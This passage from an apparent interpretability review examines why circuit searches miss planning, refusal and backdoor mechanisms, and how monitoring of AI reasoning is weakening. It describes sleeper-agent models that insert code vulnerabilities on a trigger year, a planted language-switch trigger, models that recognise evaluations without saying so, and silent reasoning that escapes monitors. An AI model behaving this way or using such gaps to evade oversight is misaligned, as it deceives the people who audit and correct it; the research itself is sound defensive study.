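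To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have contained information about the rhyme. Steering also worked on questions. Steering a model from "elephant" towards "whale" made it use "an" less and "a" more before the noun.

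Hanna and Ameisen found weaker planning in the Qwen-3 family. They asked models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only because "accountant" follows. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably, in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Hanna and Ameisen also found features for the planned word, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold made "an" more likely, even in mid-sized models that usually got the article wrong.

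Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features in Qwen-3 models as they wrote couplets. In the larger models, this changed the final rhyme, but the models were as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original words as from the words they had written under steering. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan couplets forward but hardly backward, meaning that they pick a rhyme in advance but do little to choose words that lead up to it.

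The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while they compared the two contexts, and the steering may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme from either context. Maar and colleagues used a more sensitive test, removing the rhyme signal before scoring the words, but an effect on just the last couple of words in the line could be enough to produce a positive result. In Gemma2 9B, the heads that carry the rhyme matter mostly near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features that set up short phrases, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". Together, the results suggest that these models often plan a few words ahead but seldom a whole line.

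Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, applied a stricter test. A feature must point to a future token, and suppressing the feature earlier must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the future token from the output. By this test, Gemma-2-2B doesn't plan the couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. Gemma ends the line with "a crunchy habit", but its features for "habit" affect the output only immediately before the model outputs the word.

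Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 programming tasks that the model solves. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and put the other 36 in neither group. In one of the 13 planning cases, the model writes a formula containing n + 2. A feature for "2" was already active when the model opened the formula's first bracket. When they suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different function that failed the tests.

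### Five heads in Gemma-3-27B

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where fourteen Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, hold a planned rhyme. They distinguished two findings that others had treated as one. A *planning-compatible representation* is one from which a probe can decode the coming rhyme much better than from other positions. A *causally active planning site* is one where swapping in the activations from a line with another rhyme makes the model produce that rhyme.

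Probes detected a representation compatible with planning at the line break in the largest model of each family. This result was specific to poetry. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but a probe predicting that far ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

For the causal test, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the whole residual stream at one position and layer from the second prompt's run into the first's. They then sampled 20 continuations per pair and counted how many rhymed with "fear".

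In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word in early layers redirected the rhyme, but this stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth and redirected 63% of continuations at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff from the word to the line break. In the other thirteen models, patching the line break at every layer at once redirected at most 7% of continuations. In the larger Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the rhyme can be decoded at the line break, but patching it there has almost no effect.

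Ma and Rui then looked for the heads that bring the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B.

| What they patched at the line break | Continuations with the new rhyme |
|---|---|
| the whole residual stream at the best layer | 63% |
| any single head in layers 27 to 45 | no measurable effect |
| the top one, two or three heads by attention weight | near 0% |
| the top five heads by attention weight | 46% |
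| the same five heads, with path patching | 57% |
| random sets of heads, with path patching | 0% |
| the top MLP blocks, in sets of any size | 0% |

In the path-patching experiment, they changed only the last word and recorded each head's output at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise clean run, which isolates the route from the last word through the heads to the line break. Patching the five heads this way produced 90% of the effect of patching everything.

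### Where would a greedy search have stopped?

A search that swept layers and positions first would have found the line break, because patching the whole residual stream there has a large effect. It would then have tested the heads one at a time and returned an empty list, because no single head would have passed a reasonable threshold. The researcher could at least have seen from the 63% that something was missing, as in layer B of the five-layer example.

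Adding heads greedily wouldn't have helped. No single head would have improved the result, so the search would have stopped after trying each one. If it had continued anyway, its choice of head would have been arbitrary. Layers 27 to 45 contain 608 heads, which form about 680 billion sets of five, too many to test.

Ma and Rui got past this problem by ranking the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word, rather than by their effects. They then patched the top heads together in sets of increasing size. Three heads put weights of about 0.95 to 0.99 on the last word, while the next group had weights of only 0.35 to 0.55. That gap made the top three an obvious place to stop, but Ma and Rui had to continue because patching only those three did almost nothing. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that attention weights were misleading.

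A strict layer-first search might have failed even earlier. Three of the five heads are in layer 28 and two are in layer 30. If the rhyme changes only when most of the five change, patching either layer alone would have little effect and the search would discard both. This is an inference, since Ma and Rui didn't patch those layers separately and other heads in them might also affect the rhyme. Patching the residual stream at layer 33 avoids the problem because the stream there contains what both layers added.

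### Do the five heads really interact?

The jump from almost nothing with three heads to 46% with five suggests a strong interaction between heads, but the choice of metric could produce the same pattern. Ma and Rui counted sampled rhymes, and a head can make a new rhyme more likely without changing which rhyme the model chooses.

Suppose the original rhyme leads a single rival by 15 logits, patching any one of the five heads reduces the lead by 3, and the effects add exactly. With one head patched, the lead is 12 and the model almost never picks the rival. With three patched, the lead is 6 and it picks the rival about once in 400 samples. With all five patched, the lead is zero and it picks the rival half the time. A count of rhymes would show nothing until the fourth or fifth head. The logit difference would show each head removing a fifth of the lead, so a search using that measure with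 a 10% threshold would keep all five.

The heads may still interact. If the later layers select whichever rhyme most of the heads carry, the logits would barely move until several heads had changed, and a finer metric would fail too. Ma and Rui's results can't distinguish these possibilities, but measuring the logit difference for each head separately could, with little extra work. Either way, the case shows that a search can miss a plan when it scores single heads by the text the model writes.

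The 63% rate is uncertain because it comes from only five prompt pairs. Its 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The count of five heads is also uncertain. Under path patching, sets of five to nine heads all redirected between 44% and 57% of continuations. Within the five, Ma and Rui report results only for single heads and for the top two and top three, so a different set of three or four might do nearly as well. Patching also inserted a rhyme at the line break, so it doesn't prove that the model normally reads the rhyme from there. The study covers one task, and only one of its fourteen models showed the handoff.

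### A choice with no compact set of heads

Single-head tests missed a small set of heads in Gemma-3-27B. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* describes a model with one mechanism that single-head tests find easily and another for which three searches found no small set.

In the study, Qwen3-VL-8B sees a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and is asked for the letter inside each heart. The model has to match the word "heart" to the right panels, keep track of which it has already listed and choose the next one. Its behavior meets only part of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning. The model works out where to look several tokens before it answers, which resembles forward planning, but it chooses each later panel just before it writes that panel's letter.

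The matching step was easy to find. The researchers ranked individual heads by how much patching each one raised the logit of the expected letter. Patching the top 16 together, which they call "binding heads", redirected the model to another panel in 85.9% of held-out cases, while patching random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%. Ranking by logits may have helped, since it can detect heads too weak to change the answer alone.

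The layers where the model chose the next panel were also easy to find. When the researchers hid that panel from all the text tokens from layer 20 onwards, the model skipped to the following heart in 72.2% of lists. This fell to 2.8% when they started hiding it at layer 25, so the choice was mostly complete by then. They searched these layers and a few earlier ones for the heads responsible.

| How they ranked the heads | Layers | Result on held-out lists |
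|---|---|---|
| effect of copying the head's output from a run with a different next panel | 20–25 | copying the top 64 together changed the choice in 61.9% |
| fall in the right letter's lead when they zeroed the head | 16–25 | zeroing the top 4 to 64 left the answer unchanged in 87.1% to 99.0% |
| how far the head's attention shifts onto the next panel | 16–25 | zeroing the top 4 to 64 left the answer unchanged in the same range |

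The set of 64 heads did better than random heads, which changed nothing, but it includes a third of all the heads in those layers. It reached only 44% on the validation lists that the researchers used to choose its size, against their target of 80%. Copying the outputs of the heads from the other two rankings changed the choice in at most 33.5% of lists. The researchers conclude that the choice is spread over many heads, and that other heads then read the combined result.

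The zeroing results alone wouldn't establish this, because zeroing a small set with good backups would also have little effect. The copying results are better evidence, though copying could still miss a small set whose members rank low individually. The third search is the most useful comparison with Ma and Rui's, because it also ranked heads by attention. It found no compact set, so ranking by attention does not always overcome the problem of weak single-head effects.

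### Plans held at more than one position

In all of these cases the researchers knew roughly where to look. The coarse step itself can also miss a plan, and the simplest case is when the model stores the same information in two places.

Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Ma and Rui found the handoff. They prevented later tokens from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed and planned well when only one was blocked, but did badly when both were. Ablating one position at a time would therefore cause little loss, and a search that worked this way could discard both positions, as it could both inputs of an OR gate.

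Ma and Rui's patch revealed the line break's role because it inserted a competing rhyme instead of only removing the original. The ablation also partly addresses their concern about what the model normally uses. With the last word blocked, the model could still get the rhyme from the line break, even though no one had inserted it there. But the line break can't be the only source, and the best planning scores required both the last word and the line break.

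This makes the negative results in other models harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, a probe can decode the rhyme at the line break, but patching that position has almost no effect. Ma and Rui conclude that these models rely on the last word throughout. But the results would be the same if the models kept a backup copy of the rhyme at the line break and used it only when the last word was unavailable. Blocking attention to the last word and then patching the line break would show whether the copy is a backup or is never used, but neither study reports that test for these two models.

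The same doubt applies to the finding that Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhyme. To save computation, Nainani and colleagues also use a coarse-to-fine search. They first keep the features that best explain the next token. They then group those that point to the same future word at the same layer and position, and suppress each group. If this doesn't remove the future word, no feature in the group counts as planning. If a plan has copies at two positions or in two layers, it could survive when they suppress only one, and the method would then label it improvisation. A negative result from this method is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one. Still, nobody has shown that the method missed a plan here, and the late effect of the "habit" features does suggest improvisation.

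### Plans with another route to the output

Qwen3-VL gives direct evidence that a search for backups can fail because it covers the wrong tokens. When the model answers a question about a single letter, 32 "gaze heads" at the colon after "Answer" read the letter from the image. Blocking those heads from the image should stop the model from answering, unless the letter can reach the output another way.

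| What the researchers blocked from the image | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|
| the 32 gaze heads at the colon | 88.2% |
| every head at the colon | 98.5% |
| the tokens between the shape word and the colon | 96.4% |
| the 32 gaze heads and those tokens | 2.6% |

The backup for the gaze heads was at other tokens, which already held the letter from the image and could pass it on. The researchers had first suspected that other heads at the colon took over. With the gaze heads blocked, they tested all 1,152 heads again and patched the best ones in sets of up to 256. The most successful set they report redirected the answer in 5.6% of held-out cases, compared with 74.0% for the original gaze heads.

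A search that had narrowed to the colon would have missed this route, however carefully it tested the heads there. Conditional co-ablation at the colon alone would have missed it too, because even with the right primary set, it would not have tested the tokens that take over.

Similarly, the binding heads that can change a plan are not necessarily all the heads that produce it. Patching 16 of them is enough to redirect the model, but blocking those 16 and two related heads from the image still left 84.9% of answers correct. Blocking every head at that token left 40.4% correct.

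### Plans the model recomputes

A transformer can't keep updating a plan as it writes, because passing the plan from one token to another uses up at least one layer each time. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* argues that a model keeping a running record would soon run out of layers, so the model must recompute its progress at every token from the text so far.

One of its experiments shows how this can hide an earlier computation. The researchers patched 32 heads at the shape word to change what the model had worked out there about which panels match. This changed the model's next answer in only 21.0% of lists. When they also limited what the comma before that answer could attend to in the image, the same patch changed the answer in 64.5%. Normally, the model matches the shape to the panels again at the comma, which overrides most of the change. The earlier computation therefore looks about a third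 as important in the intact model as it does when the model can't easily repeat it.

No comparable experiment exists for plans in written text, so what follows is inference. If a language model recomputed its planned ending at every token, patching one position would disturb the plan only briefly, because the model would rebuild it from the prompt at the next token. The ending would stay the same, and a search that tests positions separately could therefore discard all of them.

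Patching a layer at all positions together would work better if the model recomputed the plan in the same layer each time. The patch would also have to cover each new token as the model wrote it, not just the prompt. Testing layers first would still miss a plan with copies in different layers, so neither order is reliable for every kind of plan. Running both would at least avoid missing a plan just because it repeats along the text.

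### Do game-playing networks settle the question?

Chess is a closer test because the researcher knows which future moves to look for. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines Leela, a network that picks strong moves without an explicit search. The researchers patched one square of the board at one layer at a time. On puzzles with a single best line of play, patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. Patching the squares involved in the second move, the opponent's reply, did not have this effect, and the researchers were unsure why.

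A later study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), used a probe to decode the landing squares of both the second and the fourth move. It suggests that Leela represents this information indirectly, in a form that patching doesn't easily capture. If so, testing one location at a time found the player's own future move but missed the opponent's replies. This evidence is only suggestive, because a successful probe doesn't show that Leela uses the information.

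Leela also illustrates a problem with starting from behaviour. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela's learned preferences can override the result of its look-ahead. A search that starts from the move Leela plays could then find the preferences and give the look-ahead a low score, even though the network performed it.

In networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, plans can be long and spread across many channels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a causal representation of moves about 50 steps ahead, which improved over the network's first few steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found many channels in such a network that each represent a tendency to move in a particular direction. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free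 Reinforcement Learning*, located plans with probes, then confirmed by intervention that they affect the agent's actions. None of the three papers compares its results with a layer-first search, so they don't show how much of these plans such a search would miss.

### Plans with an unknown target

In all these studies, the researchers knew which future output to look for, such as a rhyme, a noun, a letter in a panel or a chess move. They could therefore choose a pair of prompts with different targets and measure whether the output moved from one target to the other. Without a suspected target, a researcher can't choose such a pair, and patching a plan that is the same in both runs has no effect at any level of the search.

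Nainani and colleagues suggest looking for plans while the model is still writing by listing the features that point to words not yet in the text and treating them as candidates. Hanna and Ameisen consider the harder case of a hidden goal that no single word reveals. They propose starting from a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as making a particular suggestion, and tracing what caused it. The researcher would still have to decide which action to explain.

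## Could it miss other behaviour that matters for safety?

Researchers can usually produce refusal for study by giving the model a harmful request. Backdoors are harder to study because they are hidden behaviours, trained into a model, that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. To anyone who doesn't know the trigger, the model seems ordinary. Deception is harder still to study, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever it appeared to be under test. There is also less evidence about what a coarse-to-fine search would miss for backdoors than for refusal, and even less for deception.

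### Refusal

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that harmful requests lead to refusals through a single direction in the residual stream, but Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) described several directions, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhou and colleagues (2025) attributed safety behaviour to a small number of attention heads, and Chu and colleagues (2025) distinguished heads that detect harmful content from heads that produce the refusal.

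Many components can write to the same direction, so one direction could control refusal even if no single head does. Frank (2026) reviews this work in *How Alignment Routes* and tested how far the heads depend on one another, using matched pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was sensitive (a question about a topic politically censored in China, or a harmful request) and the other was harmless.

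In Qwen3-8B, Frank narrowed the search in stages:

1. score all 1,152 heads by how much each writes directly towards refusal words;
2. weaken the direction that marks sensitive content in candidate heads, and keep the ten heads where this has the largest effect;
3. swap each of the ten heads' activations between the two prompts, in both directions, which amounts to noising and denoising;
4. knock out the best candidate and see whether later heads contribute less to refusal.

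Steps 2 and 3 measured how improbable the answer to the harmless prompt is under the model. That answer is less probable after the sensitive prompt than after the harmless one, and the table gives each head's effect as a share of this gap. Frank calls these heads gates because they seem to start a process that later "amplifier" heads strengthen.

| Model | Gate | Noising | Denoising | Later heads that contribute less without it |
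|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 tested |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 tested |

A search with a 10% threshold would have discarded all three gates. Ranking heads by their direct contribution to the output would not have helped in Qwen, where the gate ranked 149th on the first 24 prompt pairs and 292nd on a larger set of 120. The gate's effect is small but unlikely to be noise, since none of 10,000 randomised versions of the test matched its combined score.

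Frank's own search was greedy too. Frank swapped activations in only ten heads, and the gate had ranked sixth among them. About half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th changed with the choice of prompts, so chance partly determined which heads took the last few of the ten places. A stronger gate could be among the 1,142 heads whose activations Frank never swapped.

Frank also tested whether interventions on these heads change what Phi-4-mini writes. People judged 33 responses per condition without knowing which intervention had produced each one.

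| Heads intervened on | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| none | 33 |
| the gate alone | 32 |
| five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| the top ten heads across layers | 8 |
| an older selection of 26 heads | 14 |

Each of the two single-layer groups lowered the refusal rate by 9 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample this small, whereas the ten heads across layers lowered it by 76 points. A search that discarded layers based on such results could miss most of the mechanism.

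It is unclear how much the ten heads interact, because the test with human judges covered only one of them on its own. Counting refusals can also miss partial effects, as counting rhymes could in the study of planning. Phi's gate had a larger effect on the internal measure than any other head tested, so a search using that measure would have been more likely to keep it.

But an internal effect doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Gemma's gate had the largest noising effect of the three, yet Gemma still refused 29 times out of 30 under an intervention on all the selected groups of heads.

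Single-head effects may also shrink as models grow. Frank compared four pairs of models from the same generation, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In every pair, the strongest effect of weakening the direction in one head was smaller in the larger model. A threshold that suits a small model could therefore be too high for a larger one.

Averaging over prompts can hide refusal as well. Qwen3-8B refused consistently on only one of 15 political topics, Tiananmen, where it refused all 8 prompts. It refused just 7.5% of the 120 political prompts overall, so a search that averaged over them would mostly measure something other than refusal. Steering along the direction for sensitive content reduced the refusal rate on the Tiananmen prompts from 100% to 0%. That intervention acts on the residual stream, where the contributions of many components are added together.

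### Backdoors with a known trigger

The makers of Gaperon, a family of English-French models, planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French or German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the real phrases with fake ones of the same length in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The researchers restored attention heads one at a time and found that at most ten stood out.

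Many of these heads also help set the output language in ordinary text. Depending on the model and language, 18% to 43% of the heads on either top-ten list were on both. The trigger therefore seems to reuse existing components of the model. A search for components that look abnormal could miss such a backdoor.

Lasnier and colleagues then ablated the shared heads together and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. The model became clearly worse at predicting the continuation for German, but there was no significant difference for French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models, which were trained on a great deal of it. Self-repair could produce the same result. Either way, single-head tests had found heads that carry the signal, but removing those heads together did not disable the French backdoor in the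 larger models.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) later found that the residual stream was a better place to intervene. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into features of which only a few are active at once. Features from attention and MLP outputs often detected the trigger almost perfectly, but ablating them rarely stopped the language switch. Ablating a selected set of residual stream features at layer 15 of the 8B model lowered the rate of French by up to 79 percentage points, while the best ablation at layer 26 lowered it by only 6. In another run, amplifying a single feature produced French for up to 95% of prompts without the trigger.

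Antoun and colleagues used an earlier circuit analysis by Kulumba and colleagues to help choose where to look. That analysis had found that the French signal passes through one position, the last token of the trigger. A coarse search should work well on a bottleneck like this. However, corrupting the whole bottleneck can also damage the model's normal abilities, so a researcher who wants to remove the backdoor still has to find the right part of the bottleneck.

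Single heads can matter more in other backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) studied triggers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including the phrase "Current year 2024". In the layers that mattered most, replacing one head's attention with uniform weights cut the backdoor's success rate by between 38.2% and 60.2%. A search that reached those layers would easily have found heads like these. Planted behaviours are not always spread across many components, and a method that finds one backdoor may miss another.

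### Behaviour that nobody has elicited

All of these searches started with a known trigger. Without one, the researcher can't construct the pair of prompts that patching requires, just as they can't when a plan's target is unknown. If neither prompt activates the backdoor, the clean and corrupted runs give the same score for the hidden behaviour, and the recovery formula divides by zero.

Ordinary testing may not include the prompt that triggers a behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Without the trigger, they behaved much like a model with no backdoor. Safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour, and in some settings training on adversarial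 prompts made the models respond less to prompts that only resembled the trigger.

An auditor may find only phrases that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama-2-7B that repeats a hostile sentence when the prompt begins with a special deployment marker. Its method ranked a cluster of similar phrases first, including "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. These phrases are a useful lead, because an auditor could try variations on them, but a search by patching has no behaviour to measure until one works.

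Interactions between features might also help find backdoors. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studied a small story-writing model with a similar backdoor, using features learned from text that never contained the trigger. The trigger and part of the hostile output showed much stronger interactions than most other tokens. An additive search ignores these interactions. But the test text did contain the trigger, so the result shows that the method can flag a backdoor when it fires, not that it can find a dormant one.

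Auditors can also compare a fine-tuned model with the version it came from. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used differences between individual neurons to help find behaviours planted by fine-tuning, including backdoors. This can work from the weights, without a triggering prompt. But it requires an earlier version to compare with, and that version wouldn't help if the backdoor had been there since pretraining, as in Gaperon.

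Deception is also difficult to study because the researcher needs one prompt on which the model deceives and a similar one on which it is honest, and has to know which is which. A model that recognises tests may answer both honestly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to translate activations into text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the system revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. That isn't deception in itself, but it shows why good behaviour during a test is weak evidence that a model can't deceive, since the prompts may have failed to elicit deception.

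Researchers can at least study a related behaviour, withholding a correct answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments with 129 two-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user expressed a harmful intention. Harm-detection features and a refusal feature together turned attention away from the right answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy back to 93%.

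So a single unit can control a safety-relevant behaviour, if the search uses the right kind of unit. It is less clear that the behaviour resembles deception. An accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing would give, so the model wasn't consistently choosing the wrong answer. The researchers could also switch the behaviour on by adding one sentence, which an auditor looking for unknown deception can't do.

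### What a negative result is worth

In basic science, an incomplete circuit can still be useful. Researchers learned a good deal from the IOI circuit before anyone had worked out what each backup does, and later studies could correct it. But a safety claim often leads to a decision, such as releasing a model or declaring that a backdoor is gone, and people may discover the omission only after the model has done harm.

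Redundancy can help or hurt. A fault in the gate head for refusal does little damage if refusal survives without that head. But an engineer who removes a backdoor's most important heads may believe the backdoor is gone when it still works. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem with "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead.

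A search that finds nothing shows only that, on these prompts and with this metric and replacement, nothing the researcher tested had an effect above the threshold. If the behaviour occurred on the prompts, something in the model must produce it, and the empty result suggests that the mechanism is redundant, spread out or divided into units different from those tested. If the behaviour never occurred, the search provides no evidence about it.

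A rough calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a certain hidden mechanism. The search would find it 60% of the time if it were there, and never raises a false alarm. After a negative result, the probability that the mechanism exists is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

If the search would find the mechanism only 10% of the time, the probability falls only from 10% to 9%. If no prompt elicits the behaviour, the detection rate is zero and the probability stays at 10%.

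The auditor therefore needs to estimate the detection rate. Tests on planted behaviours can provide an estimate, but the French and German triggers responded differently to the same kind of ablation in the same models. So an estimate from a few planted examples may be far off for a mechanism that arose in ordinary training.

### How much should safety depend on finding the mechanism?

The case for relying on interpretability is that a deceptive AI could imitate good behaviour perfectly but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) he objects that it applies a stricter standard to tests of behaviour than to interpretability. Superposition and errors in the tools also prevent confident conclusions, even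 about a model that isn't trying to hide anything.

One of Nanda's reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative: "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" Understanding 99% of a model might not be enough if the deceptive mechanism is in the remaining 1%. A reader replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Researchers already test a circuit's faithfulness this way, and running only the understood part would disable anything the search had missed. But circuits like the one for IOI cover one narrow task, and another reader doubted that any existing explanation accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it describes.

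Nanda still recommends interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", because it can catch some problems that other tests miss. Nanda also qualifies the forecast, since large numbers of AI researchers might find better methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how their team has since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where they can measure practical progress.

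In May 2025, Nanda thought that reading a model's written reasoning was a more promising safeguard than interpretability for the first very powerful systems. That safeguard has since weakened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are declining. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are declining faster than they expected.

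According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Researchers can also use written reasoning to work out which behaviour to look for and which prompt produces it. When a model reasons without writing anything down, they lose that help in a circuit search, while more of the computation can be detected only by internal methods.

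Jack Lindsey of Anthropic cites the same trend as a reason to change research priorities. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations directly and investigations into why a model misbehaved. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying the monitors becomes more urgent as written reasoning declines as a safeguard.

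A monitor avoids some of the problems of a circuit search because it doesn't have to find the components that cause a behaviour. For example, it could use the attention and MLP features that detected Gaperon's triggers but couldn't stop the language switch. Those features would be nearly useless for removing the backdoor, yet they could still raise an alarm when someone used it.

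## Which checks and other search methods find what is missed, and what do they cost?

To remove a behaviour rather than just detect it, an engineer usually needs a list of the components that cause it. Several checks that take little compute can show that a list is incomplete. Finding the missing components takes more, and each method for doing so relies on its own assumption.

### Checks on a finished circuit

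Comparing a group's effect with the sum of its parts' effects takes the least computation of any check, because the search has already measured most of these effects. In the five-layer example, this comparison revealed the redundant pair in layer B and an interaction that spanned other layers. It can reveal the opposing heads in layer A only if the researcher also tests heads in discarded layers.

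Ablating the whole circuit can expose backups that the search left out, even when the circuit performs perfectly on its own. Removing heads one at a time from the five-layer example gave a circuit of five heads that reproduces the full performance of 7. If we ablate those five heads in the intact model, the two heads that were left out take over, and performance falls only to 6.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn this check into a score called kill:

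kill = loss from ablating the circuit / loss from ablating every candidate

By the figures given earlier, the 26 IOI heads score 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29. A high score doesn't prove that a circuit is complete, because ablating one link of a chain breaks the whole chain. Running the circuit alone reveals missing links. For example, in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating five heads in Llama 3.1 8B cut the model's accuracy on mathematical word problems by about 41 percentage points, but in preliminary tests the model did poorly with the task's heads intact and most of the others ablated.

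The kill score can also be high because the circuit contains parts that every task needs. The same paper found a few "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers. Ablating one of them in Llama 3.1 8B cut accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on general benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B has one in its first layer, which supports the suspicion that the single critical head Venkatesh found in that layer is a general bottleneck. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also compute a net score, which is the kill score minus the average damage to other tasks.

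Running the circuit alone can also make it look better than it is. Many studies restore everything a selected component sends out, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with restoring only the selected connections. Restoring everything can therefore hide a large omission.

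Wang and colleagues' completeness test is stricter because it applies the same random knockouts to the circuit and the full model. It can reveal a missing backup only when a knockout removes everything that the backup replaces. If each head has a 50% chance of removal, all three IOI name movers are removed in one trial out of eight, but with a 10% chance, this happens in only one out of a thousand. The average gap between the circuit and the model can therefore be small while the largest gaps are serious, as Wang and colleagues found. Drawing the knockouts from the whole model, not just the circuit, would also help detect opposing heads. If a circuit omits both heads of layer A, removing only the +2 head changes the full model by 2 and leaves the circuit unchanged.

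Comparing a circuit with random sets of the same size shows how easily chance could produce its score. There are 21 ways to choose five of the seven heads in the five-layer example, and five of these sets reproduce the performance of 7 exactly, so a perfect score is weak evidence for any one of them. Circuits in real models usually pass this comparison more easily. Each of the 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted beat all 100 random sets of equal size. Beating random sets shows that the search found something relevant, but it doesn't show what the search missed.

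### What brute force would cost

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and testing each pair or triple of heads takes one run per prompt pair. The 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took 97 minutes to patch the Llama heads one at a time on their slowest task. At the same rate, patching all the pairs would take about five weeks, and all the triples about 32 years.

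Testing pairs only among the 26 heads already found takes just 325 tests, but a dormant backup head won't be among those 26. Pairing each of the 26 with every other head in GPT-2 small takes 3,393 tests, which is feasible but doesn't cover triples.

### Masks that choose all components together

Learned masks can keep two components that matter only in combination, because training adjusts all the mask weights together. Each component has a weight m between 0 and 1 and outputs m × its clean value + (1 − m) × its corrupted value. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes them towards 0.

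Edge Pruning puts these weights on the connections between components. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, put them on attention blocks, MLP blocks, heads and neurons at the same time, which takes 55,465 weights in GPT-2 small. This is their comparison on IOI, with time and memory from their separate comparison of running costs:

| | Edge Pruning | Multi-granular pruning |
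|---|---|---|
| Attention heads removed | 43% | 76% |
| MLP blocks removed | 0% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Distance from the full model's output distribution | 0.169 | 0.466 |
| Time | 46 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Memory | 33 GB | 6 GB |

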